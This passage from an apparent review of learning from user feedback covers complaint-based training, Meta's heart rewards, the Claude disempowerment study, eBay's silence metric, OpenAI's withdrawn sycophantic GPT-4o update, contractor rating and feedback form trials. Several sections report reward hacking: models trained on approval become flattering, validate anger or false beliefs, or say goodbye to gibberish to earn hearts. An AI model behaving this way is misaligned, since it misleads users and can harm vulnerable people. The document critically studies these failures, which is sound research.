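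The key comparison was with new answers to random requests, because a small model will improve by imitating a stronger one whether or not anybody complained. The researchers also tried Kahneman-Tversky Optimization on the original answers, using only whether the feedback was positive or negative. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions that people wrote for the purpose, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench, which come from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

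| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Old answers, marked positive or negative | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

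Using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench but much worse results than random requests on WildBench. With data from LMSYS, both models again scored lower on WildBench than with random requests, and using the complaint helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from copying GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't require any user feedback.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear and detailed, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the actual instructions less closely. In the plot example, if the user never asked for a label, an answer without one was not exactly wrong, and a model trained to add it has learned to supply things nobody requested. The researchers saw something similar when they used a reward model to compare the two kinds of new answer. The answers written with the complaint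 in view won only 19% of the time when judged on the original request alone, and only 48% even when the complaint counted as part of the request.

### Rewarding hearts on Meta AI

Meta's experiment with hearts had a more favourable result, at least by its own measure. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to lasting satisfaction. To test the link to satisfaction, they looked at which new users were still active in their second week, adjusting for how much they had used the chatbot on the first day. Users who gave hearts were more likely to stay, as were users who gave a thumbs-up, though that link was weaker. Users who gave a thumbs-down were more likely to leave.

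This correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts will make people stay, because someone who already enjoys the chatbot is likely both to send hearts and to come back.

The reward model was good at predicting hearts. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the message with the heart higher 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on 10,000 prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts those versions had produced in live use. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and they concluded that it would probably be useful only for tone and style.

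The researchers separately tested whether a model can learn from feedback on single answers, without a second answer for comparison. They took a public dataset of paired answers and kept one answer from each pair, labelled as accepted or rejected. A model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs. This is encouraging, but every answer in the test had a deliberate label, whereas nearly all the "rejected" answers on Meta AI are ones that nobody reacted to.

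For the live test, Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the assistant, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Giving hearts a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% compared with the ordinary version, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one user can send many hearts.

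The assistant had mostly become more cheerful. It used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users often send a heart at the end of a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Training therefore raised the share of answers containing the word from 0.7% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the large one. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation, the version with the large weight answered gibberish by wishing the user well and saying goodbye, and did so again each time the user wrote more.

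The average score from the helpfulness model, which Meta had fitted to annotators' choices, fell from 1.53 to 1.46 with the small weight and to 1.28 with the large one. The scale has no natural zero, so the percentage drops that Han and colleagues report, about 4% and 16%, mean little. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the larger drop, 0.25, means that annotators would choose the new version's answer over the old one's about 44% of the time. The share of unsafe answers to deliberately provocative prompts rose from 11.4% to just under 13%.

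The annotators would have preferred the version that users rewarded least. Users may have wanted warmth that the annotators' guidelines gave too little weight. Replying to gibberish with a goodbye is harder to defend. The live test counted hearts, so it could not show whether people found the answers more useful or were more likely to return.

### Filtered complaints as a reward

Peng and colleagues cleaned their data much more thoroughly before training. An AI model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted users' follow-up messages from WildChat into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, with an ambiguous level in the middle. Sensible follow-up questions counted as mildly positive, since they suggest the user is engaged. The researchers discarded the ambiguous messages, which left 186,000 answers scored from 1 to 4, and trained reward models to predict the score.

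The researchers first counted some of the ambiguous messages as approval. If a user had reacted well to a nearby answer on the same subject, the researchers assumed that the user was happy with this one too. That added about 12,000 positive examples. They checked the assumption in only 20 cases, and it held in 18.

They also looked for users who had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected 572 labels from these complaints, 0.3% of the data. On a test where the right response to a sensitive request was to refuse, the smaller reward model chose correctly 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. Refusals are rare in WildChat, so much of what the model learned about them probably came from these few hundred examples.

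Correcting the labels lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests, where the model should score a helpful answer above a refusal. A reward model trained on feedback from angry users scores refusals too low in general, and fixing this can make it score them too high.

The larger reward model scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length and pick the correct answer. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. The larger model was weaker on RewardBench, where it scored 86.0% against 95.1% for the best conventional model. Peng and colleagues think users tend to complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong, which would train the model not to treat length as a sign of quality. If so, users who try out an answer have information that a paid rater with three minutes lacks.

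Reward models also did consistently better when the same amount of training data came from ten times as many users. This fits the idea that a few heavy users' habits can distort a reward. But more users also ask a wider range of questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from the variety of their judgements or of their questions.

Finally, the researchers used the reward model to train an assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts and learned to prefer the highest-scoring one over the lowest-scoring. Its average on six tests, including mathematics and instruction-following, rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% after training with a conventional reward model. The assistant barely improved when it learned from answers written in advance instead of fresh ones.

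Some of this success may not be due to the users. The model that sorted the follow-up messages also had the answers as input, so its labels may partly reflect its own assessment of those answers. Peng and colleagues also built their reward models on Qwen3, which is newer than the base models of many of the conventional reward models.

### Why the results differ

| | Liu and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
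|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Praise and complaints in conversation | Hearts | Praise, complaints and signs of engagement |
| Filtering | Little | Little | Ambiguous messages removed, refusals checked |
| Measure of success | Graded answers to test questions | Hearts in live use | Tests of the reward model and of an assistant |
| Result | Mixed | More hearts, lower helpfulness scores | Better scores on most tests |

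The choice of measure explains part of the difference. Han and colleagues trained the assistant to earn hearts and then counted hearts, so some success was likely. Liu and colleagues set a harder test by checking whether feedback added anything to what the models could learn from a stronger model alone. Their trained models nearly always beat the untrained ones, so the training would have looked successful if they had made only that comparison.

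Filtering probably matters as well. Peng and colleagues ignored any message whose meaning was unclear, whereas Liu and colleagues relied on a detector that missed most feedback and often flagged feedback where there was none. But filtering does not help with every signal. Han and colleagues removed unsafe conversations from their data, but this barely reduced the reward model's bias against refusals, so they relied on a separate safety reward instead.

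The studies also used complaints differently. Peng and colleagues treated a complaint as evidence that an answer was bad, and let the reward model generalise from thousands of such cases. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model used the complaint as a guide to what to write, so one user's afterthought could become part of the ideal answer. Both teams used WildChat, so someone could run both methods on the same conversations and test them on the same questions to see how much each difference contributes.

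### Approval of conversations that may harm the user

Users may also approve of conversations that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied disempowerment in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They use the term for cases where a person comes to believe something false, makes a value judgement that isn't truly their own, or acts against their values. Transcripts rarely show what happens to people afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory of persecution, call a partner "toxic", or write every message to a romantic interest.

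Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million ordinary conversations. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across topics, so it isn't just a result of people rating conversations about relationships more favorably than conversations about code.

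Users also gave above-average ratings where they appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had gone against their own values by acting on Claude's words or judgements. Sharma and colleagues explain that the software often recognised these cases by users' expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. People give a thumbs-down when they know that something went wrong, so those who have come to believe something false have no reason to, like the simulated users who gave good ratings to an assistant that lied about their bookings.

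The study confirms a link between approval and potential harm, but it doesn't show that users approved because of the harmful element, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The figures also cover only people who voted, so they may partly reflect which satisfied users bother to vote.

Changes in who votes also make trends hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Claude may have changed, or its users may have become more willing to confide in it. Sharma and colleagues also point out that as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people may vote in response to them. Emotional conversations would then make up a larger share of rated conversations even if they had not become more common overall.

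A reward model can be less biased than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might tempt an assistant into disempowering answers, and kept the 360 that most often drew such answers in a trial. They then generated 32 new answers to each and picked the ones scored highest by a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This did not much change the share of disempowering answers, so the reward model did not reproduce the users' apparent preference for them, but it did little to counteract it.

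### Counting silence on eBay

Online marketplaces have dealt with missing feedback for longer than AI companies have, and eBay tested a way to use it. Nosko and Tadelis argue in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015 working paper, published in a journal in 2026) that a buyer's silence can be a sign of a bad experience. About 65% of buyers left feedback, and those who had a bad experience often didn't, partly because a seller might harass them over a complaint.

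Nosko and Tadelis therefore divided each seller's positive ratings by their total transactions, including unrated ones. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative. eBay would show 99% positive for both. If one also had 20 buyers who left no rating and the other had 50, their new scores would be 99/120, or 82.5%, and 99/150, or 66%.

Buyers could not see or work out this score, but it predicted whether they would buy again. Among 935,000 people who joined eBay in 2011, those who bought from a seller in the top quarter on this score were about 4 percentage points more likely to buy again within 180 days than those who bought from one in the bottom quarter. eBay's public percentage did not reliably predict repeat purchases.

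In a follow-up experiment lasting nearly three weeks around Christmas 2011, eBay moved sellers with high scores up the search results for a random 10% of its US traffic. The average score of the sellers people bought from rose only slightly, from 61.6% to 62.3%. Even so, 61.85% of the people who saw the new results bought again within 180 days, compared with 61.55% of the rest. Adjusting for past purchases and other behaviour reduced the difference from 0.3 to 0.1 percentage points, but it remained statistically significant. People were no less likely to buy something during the experiment. The benefit was clearer among inexperienced buyers, who had less reason to trust the site already.

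The same formula would need changes to work for a chatbot. Silence is informative when two-thirds of buyers leave feedback, but if users react to only one message in a thousand, nearly every answer gets no reaction, whether it is good or bad. Dividing by all users would also fail to correct the earlier example, in which a flattering model won because its satisfied users voted more often. The flattering model would still win, with a thumbs-up from 1.5% of users compared with 0.8% for the better model.

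The method Nosko and Tadelis used to test their score is easier to borrow, and an AI developer could use it to test a reward. They checked whether silence predicted disputes and lost customers instead of assuming it was bad, then randomly changed search results to see whether people came back. Coming back is a less trustworthy measure for a chatbot, because someone who returns every night may have come to depend on it, whereas a buyer who returns to eBay has usually been treated well.

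## Case reports and surveys from users, raters and companies

In April 2025 OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users in a new way to train GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The resulting version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's two published explanations describe the decisions in some detail but leave out most of the numbers.

### A new reward for ChatGPT

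OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was more sycophantic, or too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions.

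OpenAI usually tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into one updated model and tests that. The April changes included new ways of using feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier chats) and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself.

The reward for GPT-4o already combined several signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It does not say what the primary signal was or how much weight that signal or the votes had.

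Several changes to a reward can be harmful together even if each is harmless alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original reward scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and that each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 points in favour of the flattering answer. The candid answer still scores 0.6 points higher after any one change and 0.2 points higher after any two. After all three, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. A developer who tested each change alone would not see this reversal.

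In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for quitting a job may sincerely like the answer that evening but a month later regret quitting.

Careless voting is an unlikely explanation, because random votes would not favour flattery. More likely explanations are systematic error, if many users like being agreed with, and non-response bias, if flattered users were more inclined to vote. OpenAI published nothing about who voted, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

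### Why the tests did not stop it

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests of its mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also runs safety tests, which at the time focused on malicious users, and asks experienced staff to talk to the model in what it calls "vibe checks". Finally, it runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their votes, their choices between answers and how they use ChatGPT.

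The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new model.

That result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of vote that had helped train the model. Meta's experiment with hearts had a similar weakness, but its researchers also tracked a separate helpfulness score, which fell.

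Some staff who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed a few experts' unease against favourable test results and released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI monitored use of the model, including user feedback, over the weekend after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Users' reactions, which had helped cause the problem, also helped reveal it. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions included in every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

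OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It said it would block releases based on testers' judgement or indirect measurements, even when an A/B test looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for interested users, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when collecting and using feedback, but did not say how it would measure that satisfaction.

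### How much of the blame belongs to the votes

The update changed several things at once, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. To isolate the effect of the votes, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without them. Neither account describes such a comparison or gives a measurement of how much more sycophantic the model became.

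It is also unclear how much influence votes had before April. The first account describes them as a normal part of teaching OpenAI's models, while the second describes the signal in the April update as an additional one. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used votes in another way.

The case is consistent with the simulations in which training on users' approval produced harmful behaviour, and it makes them harder to dismiss as artificial. Approval was the only reward in most of those simulations, whereas OpenAI combined it with several others and still released a sycophantic model. But it is unclear from this case whether the votes would have caused the problem without the other changes.

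An earlier use of feedback at OpenAI went better. Cooper and Zafiroglu's *Constraining Participation* (2024) describes how the company trained reward models for GPT-4 on ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, together with additional labelled comparisons. These reward models made GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than GPT-3.5. Reports of a specific fault are probably safer to train on than general approval.

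### Strangers who rate real conversations

OpenAI also pays people to judge ChatGPT's answers to other people. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations. For each prompt, they summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise a set of possible answers. Cox, a journalist at 404 Media, saw the instructions, the rating system, some of the prompts and the contractors' chat channels.

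Under the instructions, answers should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". Contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human. They therefore apply a different standard from users, who may enjoy flattery and reward it. Cox reports that plaintiffs in various lawsuits partly blame GPT-4o's sycophancy for several suicides, though their claims are about GPT-4o in general, not the April update specifically.

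Rating conversations this way can reduce non-response bias, because a contractor can judge an answer whether or not the user pressed a button. The method works best if the company picks conversations at random, but Cox does not report how OpenAI picks them.

The drawback is that the contractor has to guess what the user wanted. Someone who asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit might want the law, a draft letter or reassurance before an awkward phone call, and the contractor cannot ask which. Writing a summary of the request first at least lets the developer see the guess. If several contractors summarise the same prompt differently, the developer knows that their ratings may differ because they read the request differently rather than because they disagree about the answers.

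Contractors sometimes see a summary of the user's past ChatGPT use, which can include where the user may live. The summary makes it easier to guess what the user wants but exposes more of the user's private life. Contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it runs conversations through a model that removes personal information. The company also says this model can miss private details or remove too much, especially from short texts. Removing too much may take away something the contractor needs to judge the answer.

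Some of the prompts that Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private, so their writers evidently did not expect a human reader. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not at first answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users about human review, but pointed to a help page after publication. Google's Gemini shows a notice that people review some saved chats. Anthropic says it reviews chats only from users who have switched on a setting. Asking permission is fairer to users, but it brings back a form of non-response bias, because people who agree may have different conversations from people who refuse.

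### Questions outside a rater's field

In December 2024, contractors who rated answers for Google lost the option to skip questions they were not qualified to judge, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company. Their old guidelines told them to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". The new ones told them instead to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

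One contractor objected that the point of skipping was to pass the question to someone better. A simple calculation supports the objection. If 80% of raters who know chemistry prefer the correct answer to a chemistry question, but half of all raters know no chemistry and choose at random, the correct answer gets 65% of the votes. If the wrong answer sounds more confident and only 30% of the uninformed raters choose the correct one, the correct answer gets 55%. The notes could prevent this if Google used them to exclude uninformed raters' judgments of accuracy.

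Google replied that raters judge style and format as well as content. A spokesperson said that the new wording need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters should judge only what they understand. People can judge formatting without knowing chemistry, but they may find it hard to judge style and content separately, since the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment overlooked more factual errors when a text sounded assertive.

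Google also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that together they help measure how well its systems work. If so, contractors' mistakes do not feed into a training reward. They could still do harm if Google relied on the measurements to choose which version to release, as OpenAI relied on its A/B test.

Inadequate training seems to be common in this kind of work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 in-depth interviews. The workers' various jobs included rating Google's search results. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its suppliers, and TechEquity is a campaign group. In the survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they had inadequate training.

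Many workers also felt rushed. Employers often assign an "average estimated time" to each task, and more than half of the workers who had such estimates said the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. The workers earned a median of $15 an hour. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for that time.

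The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced these findings on 30 September as evidence that policymakers should be concerned about working conditions. The union has an interest in the result, and workers with complaints may have been more willing to take part. The survey also measured whether people thought they had enough time, not how many errors they made. Even so, the complaint is plausible, because Wen and colleagues' readers approved many wrong answers when they had only three minutes for a long passage.

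### Raters who hand the work to AI

A rater who is short of time or knowledge can paste the question into a chatbot. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One said colleagues use AI for the work "all the time", although all three said the rules forbid it and two said people had lost their jobs over it.

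Another contractor, who had felt no joy in the job, admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, an AI-training company that had hired two of the three contractors, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

Catching contractors who use AI is difficult. Other contractors check the work for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast completion. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable and tell them to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They must not tell suspects which clues they found, since that would make AI use easier to hide. These clues are more useful for written criticism than for a choice between two answers, which has no wording to examine.

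The effect on a reward model depends on whether the chatbot is right. Suppose that 70% of raters who do their own work choose the better of two answers, and that the other 40% of the workforce follow the same chatbot:

| What the other 40% do | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|
| Judge for themselves | 70% |
| Choose at random | 62% |
| Follow a chatbot that is right | 82% |
| Follow a chatbot that is wrong | 42% |

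The 40% figure is invented, because the contractors' accounts give no rate. A good chatbot may well judge a technical answer better than an untrained contractor, so AI use can improve some of the data. But when the chatbot is wrong, the raters who copied it all make the same error, and methods that estimate reliability from agreement would rate them as more reliable. A developer that wants a chatbot's opinion can ask the chatbot directly, and would then know which judgements came from AI.

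Cox connects the practice to "model collapse", the deterioration of models trained on AI-written text. That concern applies more to contractors' written criticism than to their votes. A choice between two answers adds no new text to the training data, though it can pass on the chatbot's preferences.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described paying no attention and choosing at random, or deliberately choosing the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. That is about right for a single rater. If 70% of honest raters prefer an answer and one rater in a hundred chooses at random, the answer's share falls to 69.8%. If that rater instead always chooses the opposite of what they honestly prefer, the share falls to 69.6%, which is twice the drop.

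A developer can catch a rater who chooses at random by including golden questions, whose correct answers are already known, since that rater will get about half of them wrong. But a rater who relies on a good chatbot may answer nearly all of them correctly.

These interviews show that the problem exists at OpenAI's suppliers, but not how common it is, because they cover only a handful of anonymous contractors who chose to talk to a journalist. The number of dismissals would not be a reliable measure either, because careful cheats keep their jobs and a checker who relies on punctuation may accuse honest people.

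### Why users give feedback, or don't

Unlike contractors, who have instructions, users decide for themselves when to vote and what a vote means. In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about their reasons for voting. They recruited respondents through social media, forums for programmers and AI enthusiasts, and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. More than three-quarters of respondents were aged 18 to 34, 63% were men and 21% had worked in AI or a related field.

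About 76% of respondents said they had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had compared a new answer with the one it replaced, and 29% had written a comment. Of the 400 who had used the buttons, 213, or 40% of all respondents, said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. By contrast, the software developers who used Cider Chat voted in about 2% of conversations.

The survey greatly overstates how many people vote. Cooper's notice on OpenAI's forum, *Survey*, invited people who had already given feedback, and the researchers also asked about feedback when they screened people on Prolific. Respondents may also remember voting more often than they did. The researchers had no access to ChatGPT's logs to check this, and they say their sample does not represent ChatGPT users in general, or even those who give feedback.

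The answers are more useful as a guide to people's reasons. Of the respondents who reported no feedback through ChatGPT's buttons or comment box, 78 explained why:

| Main reason | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Did not know about the option | 27 (35%) |
| Not enough time or interest | 21 (27%) |
| Satisfied, and felt no need | 17 (22%) |
| Unsure how to give feedback | 7 (9%) |
| Other | 5 (6%) |
| Dissatisfied, but did not expect feedback to help | 1 (1%) |

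In total, 44% either did not know about the feedback option or were unsure how to use it, and clearer buttons might help them. The figure is rough, since the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points even if the 78 were a random sample. By May 2024, OpenAI had also added the requests to choose between two answers, which are harder to overlook than a small thumb icon. The survey also combines time and interest in one option, although a quicker form might persuade busy people but not indifferent ones.

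Only one respondent was dissatisfied and silent, compared with 17 who were satisfied and silent. On eBay, silence often followed a bad experience. The two findings may not conflict, because 72% of the survey's respondents used ChatGPT at least weekly. People who disliked it enough to stop using it were unlikely to be on a ChatGPT forum, and even less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

The people who wrote comments seem to have been unusually committed. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked 152 of them why they wrote their latest comment, and gave each motive one point when someone selected it and two when it was the main one. Contributing to AI development scored 159, compared with 94 for feedback about a particular use, 74 for reporting a fault, 73 for suggesting improvements and 32 for social or ethical concerns. Only 17 of the 152 had heard back from OpenAI, and 29% agreed that the company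 had addressed their reasons for commenting.

The researchers argue that the interface encourages this focus on performance. It asks each user to judge one answer alone, gives them no way to discuss it with others and doesn't let them change their vote later. The researchers want companies to talk to the public about what AI is for, instead of only collecting preferences about its answers. The survey cannot show that the interface caused the focus, because everyone used the same one and many respondents came from technical forums. But the objection to permanent votes is a good one, since someone who approved of a faulty backup script and later finds photos missing should be able to withdraw the thumbs-up.

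About 78% of respondents agreed that they were confident in their ability to evaluate systems like ChatGPT and give feedback on them. Confidence was slightly higher among younger people and those who often followed news about AI. The survey did not test whether respondents could recognise a wrong answer, and its list of reasons for not giving feedback had no option for people who could not tell whether an answer was right. People who knew they could not tell might have chosen "other", and the 17 who said they were satisfied may include some who did not realise it.

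## Trials of simpler and richer feedback interfaces

A better feedback screen could get more people to vote, help them judge correctly or collect more information from each vote. These aims can conflict, because a form that lets people express more usually takes more effort to fill in. Metz and colleagues include both expressiveness and low mental effort in their list of seven qualities of good feedback. Most trials have tested one aim at a time, and some did not train a model on the feedback.

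### Thumbs, stars and preset reasons

Clearer buttons might reach people like the ChatGPT users who told Cooper and Zafiroglu that they had not known how to give feedback. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked users for feedback. Nearly all of these asked about bad answers, but fewer asked about good ones, or asked about them in as much detail.

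The researchers worked with eBay, where 24 designers, engineers, lawyers and other staff rated the feedback forms of 12 products. Each person rated three products on 11 qualities, such as how easy the button was to find. The staff disliked jargon, including a preset complaint that the AI was "being lazy". They also disliked forms that promised to improve the model without mentioning any benefit to the user.

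The team then designed its own form and tested it with 13 eBay buyers and sellers aged 36 to 70. Each watched a clip of an AI feature, imagined a problem such as an inaccurate or offensive answer, and used a clickable mock-up to report it.

Participants readily used the thumbs buttons to report unhelpful answers. When the problem seemed serious or technical, some looked for a "report" option or customer support instead, because they thought the thumbs were only for voting. A developer who counts thumbs-down ratings may therefore miss some of the worst answers. The five-star scale did not appeal to participants, partly because they were unsure what they were rating, and one complained of "too many shades of gray".

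Everyone noticed the thumb buttons when they were below the answer, but some people missed them when they were on top of an image. Buttons are also harder to find if they appear only when users hover over an answer or hold a finger on it, which may be one reason hearts on Meta AI are so rare.

Even people who found the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons disagreed about whether they were rating the answer on the screen or the whole feature. If an assistant recommends five products in a well-written paragraph and the user dislikes the products, a thumbs-down may teach a reward model to penalize the writing. A label such as "Share feedback on image" could reduce this confusion.

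Most participants liked having a list of preset reasons and found eight manageable. But many did not realise they could choose more than one, and took "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous. Staff had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Using a misunderstood reason as a training label is worse than having no reason.

The form also had an optional comment box. It originally asked for "any other feedback", which led some people to think it was only for problems missing from the list. Frik and colleagues recommend keeping both reasons and comments optional, because people who think they must explain themselves may leave without voting. They also recommend letting users withdraw a vote for at least five to ten seconds. A window that short lets users undo an accidental vote but doesn't help someone who discovers an error a week later.

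All this is evidence about usability. The researchers did not measure how many more people would vote, whether their votes would be accurate or whether the votes would improve a reward model. Participants also knew from the start what was wrong with the answer, so the test did not cover noticing an error, which is the hardest part for many users. eBay funded the work and employs two of the authors, although the outside researchers ran the user tests. eBay could measure participation by showing the old and new forms to randomly chosen users and comparing response rates.

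### Ratings and comparisons

A form can ask people to score one answer or to choose between two. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the two methods produce the same preferences. People scored a small model's answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted an answer with a 5 as better than one with a 4. Separately, people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one or called a tie.

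| Result of the two methods | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie in both | 40.6% |
| A winner in one and a tie in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The paper describes this as 60% disagreement, but most of the mismatches involve a tie. The winners differed in about a third of the pairs where both methods produced one.

Some of the disagreement probably doesn't come from the method, because people disagree even when they all compare pairs. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half a point if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons. Switching methods may therefore change the result about as much as switching raters does.

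The researchers also trained two reward models, one on ratings and one on comparisons, using judgements by GPT-3.5 instead of people. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, and people judged the chosen answers against those of a reference model. When people compared answers in pairs, answers chosen without a reward model won 33.9% of the time, those chosen by the ratings model 39.2% and those chosen by the comparisons model 45.1%. When people scored answers instead, the two reward models improved the win rate by similar amounts, 5.0 points for ratings and 4.3 for comparisons.

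Comparisons therefore looked better than ratings only when the evaluation also used comparisons. They also had the advantage of more data, with about 46,500 comparisons collected and only 24,600 ratings. A test with known correct answers would be a fairer way to choose between the methods.

Other evidence is also mixed. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), which concerns search results, cites several earlier studies as evidence that people agree more when they compare two documents than when they score each one. But Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that adding features that had little to do with quality reversed about 35% of AI judges' preferences when they compared two answers, but 9% when they scored answers separately. A superficial difference may stand out more when the answers are side by side. Human raters may react differently,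 and an assertive tone still swayed Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers when they scored one text at a time.

For ordinary users, the larger difference may be that a comparison takes more effort than a thumbs-up, because they have to read a second answer they didn't ask for as well as the one they would have read anyway.

### When more detail helps

A finer scale can record differences in strength of opinion that a yes-or-no vote misses. Kagrecha and colleagues give the example of an abortion policy and a traffic policy that each get 60% approval. Opinions may be extreme on abortion and mild on traffic, but only a scale with more points would show this. In their study of social attitudes, with an 11-point scale, a trained method for combining answers needed 54% fewer people than simple averaging, compared with 44% fewer with a five-point scale.

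However, the researchers collected answers only on the 11-point scale and then converted them to the shorter scales. Their result shows how much information a fine scale can hold, but not whether people are more careful or more willing to answer when they have fewer options. Some of the extra detail may also be noise. The PRISM rater who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 used a very fine scale, but those scores are little help in judging the greeting.

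Another way to collect more detail is to ask about several qualities separately. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* with about 5,000 AI-generated images. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it suited a purpose, such as a T-shirt or a phone background. The researchers trained one reward model directly on the average of these ratings. They trained others in two steps, first to predict up to 12 specific qualities, such as whether the image was distorted or contained the requested objects, and then to combine these into an overall score.

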